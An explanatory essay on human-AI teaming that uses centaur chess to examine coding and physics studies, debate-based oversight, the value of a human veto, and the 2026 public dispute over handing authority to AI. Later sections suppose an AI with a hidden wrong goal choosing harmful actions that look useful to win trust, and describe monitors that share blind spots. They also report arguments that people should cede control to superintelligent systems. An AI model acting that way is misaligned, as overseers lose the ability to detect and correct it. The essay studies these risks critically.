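In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) asked 45 students and recent graduates to do two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The participants passed 17 of 90 tasks alone (18.9%) and 28 of 90 with Copilot (31.1%). Copilot on its own, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed three of 450.

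The team clearly did better than either member, but the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that AI models rarely solve. They accepted a type of task only if an ordinary commercial model solved at most 5% of examples and no leading model solved more than 10%. The tasks had vague requirements, diagrams to interpret or old code with little documentation. This selection made humans the stronger partner, and the meta-analysis suggests that teams do best when the human is stronger.

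In the teams, the AI also processed over four times as much text per task as Copilot did alone. But more computing would probably not have closed the gap, because Copilot solved only 3.1% of the tasks even with ten attempts at each. The study used the models available in Copilot in July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better ones may solve some of the tasks without help.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) has a similar limit. People scored 16–24 percentage points higher when they worked with AI, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. This suggests that they did more than copy its answers, perhaps because discussing a problem helped them solve it. But because the AI alone got those questions wrong, the team only had to do better than the human alone. To show synergy across a whole test, the team would also have to avoid replacing the AI's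 correct answers with wrong ones. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice without discussion, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong.

### The "centaur phase" in 2026

In early 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used chess to predict that human–AI teams in software engineering would be temporary. He said the field was in its "centaur phase". Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* summarises his argument that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking an engine's moves could beat any engine or human alone, but that engines have since overtaken such teams and AI will do the same in software engineering. Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering* quotes him as saying that demand for engineers might even rise during this phase, but that it "may be very brief".

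Amodei was more specific at Davos in January, when he predicted that models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months (Small, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*). Cowen used the same chess history to predict who would prosper by working with machines. Amodei's version fits the later history of chess better, but it still assumes that software will develop as chess did, and his company, Anthropic, sells AI models that write code.

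Others now use "centaur" to describe who is in charge. Neely (2026), in *Centaur or reverse centaur (Asterisk)*, explains a distinction that the historian Ada Palmer borrowed from the novelist Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person who directs a machine, and a reverse centaur serves one by checking its output and fixing its errors. In this sense, someone can be a centaur without improving on the machine.

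*The short age of dragon riders* (Tilloy, 2026) describes a partnership in theoretical physics that resembles early centaur chess. Tilloy writes that since about August 2026, publicly available models have been better than most theoretical physicists at most technical work, such as long calculations, proofs and code, but are still worse than the best researchers at finding good questions and escaping dead ends. This is one physicist's assessment, not a measurement, and Tilloy expects the human advantage to be temporary.

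If that advantage disappeared, people might still have work to do on the results. Suppose a model produced all the main ideas of a proof, and the researchers only checked and simplified it. Most of their work would come after the step that corresponds to choosing a move. It would help other people trust and use the proof, but it wouldn't show that the team was better than the model alone at finding proofs.

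### Four features of chess

Human help faded quickly in chess partly because the game has full information and a fixed goal, feedback is exact and easy to get, and computation is cheap. Much other work lacks at least one of these conditions.

A chess engine has the whole position, so its human partner has no extra information about the board. But Edwards beat Haugen by using Haugen's earlier games, which his engine did not take into account, to predict a reply. Outside chess, people often have information that the AI lacks. A doctor, for example, can examine the patient and may know things about them that nobody has written down. Most of the medical experiments remove this advantage by giving the clinician and the AI the same written case, so these experiments are closer to chess than hospital work is. However, a person with extra information can often give it to the AI instead of making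 the decision themselves. Such information is a reason for the person to decide mainly when it is hard to put into words or there is no time to pass it on.

Chess players also agree on what counts as winning. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, a reply to the JAMA essay, points out that researchers have traditionally judged health care by several kinds of measures. Two patients with the same illness may reasonably choose different treatments if one cares more about living longer and the other about avoiding side effects. A doctor working with AI could then do worse than AI alone on the measure a researcher picked but better on one the patient cares about. If the disagreement is only about the aim, though, a person can set the aim and let the AI choose how to achieve it.

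Feedback affects both how fast AI improves and how well people learn to work with it. A chess engine can play millions of games against itself, each with an exact result. Software tests and computer-checked proofs provide similar feedback, and Tilloy expects further progress because AI can be trained on such checkable tasks. If the centaur phase is short anywhere outside chess, it should be short for these tasks.

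The advantage of pairing a human with an AI may last longer than in chess when results arrive years later or depend heavily on luck, as with many medical treatments and business strategies. But poor feedback hurts the human as well as the AI. A manager who overrides an AI's hiring recommendation rarely learns how the rejected candidate would have done, so they can't easily tell whether their overrides help.

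In chess, running Stockfish for another minute costs less than a minute of a person's time, which weakens the case for adding a person. In fields where testing an idea requires a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial, nobody can try thousands of possibilities, so good judgment about which to try first is worth more. A person adds to that judgment only by seeing something the AI misses. If AI systems are expensive to run, comparative advantage may also leave people some of the work.

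## Which principle about human involvement survives without human superiority?

In early centaur chess, people were worth involving because they improved the moves. If they no longer do, the case for involving them has to rest on something other than better judgment. People might know something the machine doesn't. They might choose the machine's tools and aims, or check work they couldn't have done themselves. Or they might have a right to decide, whether or not they decide well. Chess can test all of these reasons except the last.

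### Knowing something the machine doesn't

A weaker partner can improve a decision if it has information the stronger partner lacks or avoids some of the stronger partner's errors, as long as the team can tell when to listen to it. Many researchers who study human–AI teams, including Steyvers and colleagues and Shoresh and Loewenstein, accept some version of this principle.

In Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated chess teams, the weaker partner still offered useful moves when the gap in strength was widest, but no practical manager could tell which moves they were. A human-computer team in the early 1980s could have followed a rule of thumb, trusting the program about captures and the human about pawn structure. Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko published test positions in those years on which programs did better at tactics and people did better at positional problems, especially those about pawns.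 Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a similar pattern between Maia and Leela and concluded that traditional strategic concepts no longer explained which one to trust.

A person without such a rule needs a good sense of when their judgment is reliable. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that chess researchers have paid relatively little attention to this skill, known as metacognition, or to human–AI collaboration, so there is little evidence on how well a strong player could learn when to overrule a modern engine.

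Go provides a clear case of a program making an error that people don't share. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a 2023 experiment by Tony Wang and colleagues, who trained a program specifically to beat a superhuman Go program. It succeeded, even though people could beat the new program easily. The superhuman program was evidently missing something that much weaker players had. A human partner could have helped it against this opponent, but only by noticing in time that it was heading into a kind of position it misjudged. Someone who took over at random moments would have played worse Go. The program's developers could also have trained it on the games it lost, which might have removed the need for the partner.

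This principle holds even if humans play worse than engines, but it only describes the conditions under which a weaker partner helps. It doesn't guarantee that people will keep meeting those conditions.

### Moving up a level

Another common view is that when a machine becomes better at a task, people keep their value by choosing the tools, methods and goals. Kasparov's praise of "better process" is an early version. Krakowski and colleagues reached a similar view from their data on centaur players.

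Chess has many levels of this kind, and programs have already taken over several.

| Decision | Who made it in the mid-2000s | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Which move to play | The human in the centaur | Engines now choose far better than people |
| How to score a position | Experts who wrote formulas | Networks learn to do it |
| Which program to trust | The human in the centaur | A fixed rule did it for a team of AlphaZero players |
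| What a human opponent will find difficult | Players and their seconds | Maia predicts replies, and Leela's odds versions exploit mistakes |
| How to design an engine | Developers | People still do much of this |
| What to aim for | The player | The player still decides |

In most rows, human skill was useful until someone built a program for that decision. A person who chooses between engines adds value only by choosing better than an automatic rule, so moving up a level still requires superiority, but at a different task. The principle therefore doesn't survive without human superiority, except perhaps in the last row, where a person decides what they want and doesn't have to do that better than a machine.

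The higher levels may take longer to automate because feedback is scarcer there. One game contains dozens of moves, but testing one small change to Stockfish takes tens of thousands of games. A program learning to redesign engines would therefore have far fewer results to learn from than one learning to play, although people would face the same limitation.

People who move up to a higher-level role also still need to understand the work below it. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager, a network, picked up some chess knowledge while learning which partner to rely on. They infer that a centaur player who knew nothing about chess would probably fail, and they advise people to keep learning a subject after machines surpass them at it. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from a network, not from people. If they are right, someone who gives up the lower-level work may gradually lose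 the knowledge needed to direct it.

AI development is a test outside chess. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September and was speeding up the development of the next model. The engineers presumably spend more time deciding what to build and reviewing the results. But in a November 2024 interview, Dario Amodei said that AI systems might even take over the direction of research, acting as principal investigators and giving people instructions. To find out how far this prediction has come true, somebody would have to measure how much of the development process companies have automated. The safety lab Apollo Research wants governments to receive reports on this.

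### Checking a move instead of finding it

People can sometimes verify a solution they could never have found. A 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei for making AI systems safer through debate relies on this idea. Two systems argue for different answers, and a human who couldn't have produced either argument judges which answer is right.

A forced checkmate shows how much easier checking can be. Suppose White claims to have a mate in n moves, Black has b possible replies at each turn, and White usually has w legal moves. To check the claim, a player has to look at every Black reply but only one White move each time, which gives

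b^(n−1) final positions.

To find the mate by trying everything, the player would also have to try all of White's moves, which gives

w^n × b^(n−1).

A club player can confirm a grandmaster's mate in three with complete certainty, and confirming it takes less work than finding it. If White has 30 possible moves each turn and Black has three replies to each, confirming the mate means looking at nine final positions, while finding it by trying every move means looking at 243,000. A good player or engine would find it with much less work by first trying moves that give check, but confirming it would still be easier.

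A quiet positional move is much harder to check. Suppose an engine recommends moving a rook one square to the left and scores this slightly above its second choice. No short line ends in a position where the advantage is obvious, so anyone who follows the engine's analysis to the end still has to evaluate the final position. A weaker player can often confirm that the rook move doesn't lose a piece. That rules out some bad moves, but it doesn't show that the move is good, let alone the best.

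Some proofs are also too long for a person to check. Tablebases contain forced wins that take hundreds of moves, and a player who relies on one has to trust the program that checked it. Similarly, in mathematics a program can check every step of a formal proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement, which can be much shorter than the proof, matches what the mathematicians meant.

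If a solution is hard to check, the person who finds it may not be able to persuade the rest of their group. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention research on groups that failed to solve analytical problems even though one member had found the answer. The others couldn't verify it and voted it down.

### Weak players with dishonest advisers

In 2023, volunteers tried a game called deception chess, in which a weak player received advice from three stronger ones. One adviser was honest, while the other two secretly tried to make the player lose. The advisers could discuss each move with the player and argue with one another. The organiser wanted to model a person who takes advice from AI systems without knowing which to trust. The volunteers played only two games, each lasting two to three hours.

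In the first game the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a weakened version of the engine Komodo, which the organiser rated at about 1200 to 1300. Alex won without working out whom to trust, and at the end gave a 70% probability to one of the liars being honest. On move 21 the honest adviser recommended a queen move that would have allowed Black dangerous replies. A liar argued against it, Alex agreed, and the liar's alternative turned out to be better. On move 30 the honest adviser suggested a winning pawn push that gave up material, but everyone found it too suspicious to follow. Komodo also helped by giving away a pawn.

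In the second game the player, Max, was new to chess, and all three advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. On move 22, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was short of time and took the rook. White captured his queen on the next move and soon checkmated him. Max said afterwards that he had been sure this adviser was lying, though he hadn't realised there were two liars.

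Almost any experienced player could have verified in a few seconds that the queen was hanging, but Max couldn't because he lacked the time and the basic skill. In other positions he couldn't follow lines beyond a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. The honest adviser found it harder than the liars did to justify a move that way.

The two games differed in the players and opponents as well as in the gap in strength, so they can't show how much the gap mattered. Chess also gives an honest adviser an advantage that may not exist elsewhere, because with enough time the two sides could play out their lines until one of them was clearly losing. Some participants thought that access to engines would help the honest adviser further, who could report the engine's analysis directly, while a liar would have to invent a convincing alternative. But nobody understands an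 engine's moves well enough to explain all of them.

### Weaker judges of stronger AI systems

In larger experiments, debate has helped most when the judge has something concrete to check. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without debate, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. A verified quotation works much like a forced line in chess, since the judge doesn't have to trust the debater.

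Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks later that year, using weaker language models in place of human judges. When the judges couldn't see the source text, they again did better with debate than without help. On other kinds of question, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, the results were mixed. Debate did beat advice from a single model randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Such advice is fairly easy to beat, but the result supports giving a judge two opposing advisers instead of one.

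AI can also help people look for errors. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. Reviewers who used the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but they added value by reporting fewer problems that weren't there.

A wider gap in ability makes oversight harder. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how often a weaker AI overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points above it in general ability. Their method allowed for chains of overseers, in which each trusted system helps supervise a slightly stronger one. The estimate was 52% for debate, but only about 14% for the party game Mafia, where players have to identify liars, and about 10% for finding a planted flaw in code. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score 9%. The oversight success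 rates fell further as the gap widened, so success with today's models is not good evidence that people will be able to check much stronger ones.

Human checking can therefore remain useful after people are no longer better than machines at finding solutions, but this applies to tasks more like the forced mate than the quiet rook move.

### Authority over goals

Authority over goals doesn't depend on skill at reaching them. A patient can refuse an operation that a surgeon recommends. The surgeon knows far more about operations, but most people accept that the patient decides, because it is the patient's life. Amodei has stated a political version of this principle, that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to run their own affairs.

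Chess can't test this principle because the rules fix the goal. A player may prefer an exciting loss to a dull draw, and nobody disputes their right to make that choice. But an engine's developers know its goal, so its human partner doesn't have to worry about a hidden one. With other AI systems, the possibility of a hidden goal is a practical reason for human authority, in addition to the moral one. A person's veto may make the system perform worse on average when it has the right goal, but protect people when it doesn't.

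Let q be the probability that a system pursues a wrong goal. If its goal is right it produces a value V, and if its goal is wrong it does harm H. A person with a veto blocks a share f of the useful work and a share s of the harm. The average result is

(1 − q)(1 − f)V − q(1 − s)H

and the veto improves it only if

s/f > (1 − q)V / (qH)

The ratio on the left is the probability that the person blocks something harmful divided by the probability that they block something useful. It corresponds to the likelihood ratio for overriding a chess engine.

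In an invented example, the probability of a wrong goal is 1%, V is 100 and H is 5,000.

| Veto | Result if the goal is right | Result if the goal is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −5,000 | 49 |
| Blocks 5% of everything at random | 95 | −4,750 | 46.6 |
| Blocks 5% of useful work and 60% of harm | 95 | −2,000 | 74.1 |

The person needs to be only about twice as likely to block harm as to block useful work, whereas the chess player in the earlier example needed a sign with a ratio of more than 32. If the possible harm is large enough, a veto can therefore be worth having even when the person's judgment is much too poor to improve ordinary decisions.

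An experiment that tested the system only on tasks where its goal was right would find that the person lowered the score from 100 to 95. Most of the medical trials comparing AI alone with AI-assisted doctors are like this, because the researchers score every answer against a known diagnosis. These trials can measure how much accuracy is lost when a person has authority over the system, but not what that person might prevent when the system's goal is wrong.

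### Can someone who doesn't understand the moves use a veto?

The second row of the table is a problem for this argument. A veto that blocks actions at random has a ratio of 1, and it improves the average only if the system does more harm than good overall, in which case nobody should be running the system. So a veto holder who can't tell harmful actions from useful ones protects very little.

A capable system with a wrong goal could also make the veto holder's judgment worse. It could choose harmful actions that looked useful, much as the liars in deception chess gave mostly good advice at first to earn trust. A person who can't evaluate a quiet rook move could veto it, but would have no more reason to veto that move than any other. People might therefore catch a smaller share of the harm as systems become stronger, even if they are as careful as before.

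People may still be able to veto an AI system's actions without understanding each one. They could refuse anything irreversible, or require the system to work slowly enough for its effects to become visible. Patients do something similar when they stop a treatment because they feel worse. A veto protects people only if the harm appears while there is still time to stop. People can also use other AI systems to look for problems, though monitors that share the system's blind spots will miss the same errors.

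This objection doesn't refute the moral argument for human authority, which doesn't depend on the veto preventing harm. But the right to decide is worth less to people who can't understand what they are deciding. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might then keep all their current legal powers but use them mostly to approve what machines propose.

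### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders argued publicly about human authority in November 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry agree that AI will sideline humans because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. OpenAI published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

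A week later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, insisting on human control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare it to continuing to drive when self-driving cars have fewer accidents, which puts others at risk for the sake of being in charge.

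The writer Scott Alexander goes further. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as preferring to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning it had the goals they wanted. Others, such as an OpenAI employee who writes as roon, argue from competition. Roon says that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations have done well by relying more and more on AI, and that they tend to end up doing so whatever they first intended.

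Several leaders have rejected handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, objected that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not robots. Teslo, who writes on Substack about the AI industry in San Francisco, asks how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, and where most of humanity would get to consent.

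Mills linked the case for handover to Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would also slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

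Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products as everyone else. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). All of these companies sell AI, so each has a commercial interest in appearing to be the responsible one.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said publicly. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that some decisions obviously have to pass to AI, as they already do whenever he lets Claude write code for him.

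The distinction between governing and completing a task answers much of the argument from self-driving cars. A passenger can let a car drive and still choose the destination. But large tasks often include choices about goals. A system that designs a cancer drug may have to weigh a longer life against worse side effects, and somebody has to decide how much each is worth. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. It is hard to say whether that would be completing a task or governing.

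Alexander's case applies only once people have satisfied themselves that the AI is aligned. To do that, they would have to judge a system that is far more capable than they are and probably has good reasons to look trustworthy. If they could do this reliably, a veto would lose most of its protective value. With the figures in the table, even the better veto does more good than harm only if the chance of a wrong goal is above about one in 600, and without reliable checking, nobody knows whether it is. People who value self-determination for its own sake would want to keep the veto in either case.

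Mowshowitz doubts that critics of a handover have a workable alternative, other than not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed one, which is to use AI systems to monitor others and to keep the well-behaved ones ahead of the rest. People could then catch a larger share of the harm without having to understand every action. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks this would also require a limit on how fast AI advances, and doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.
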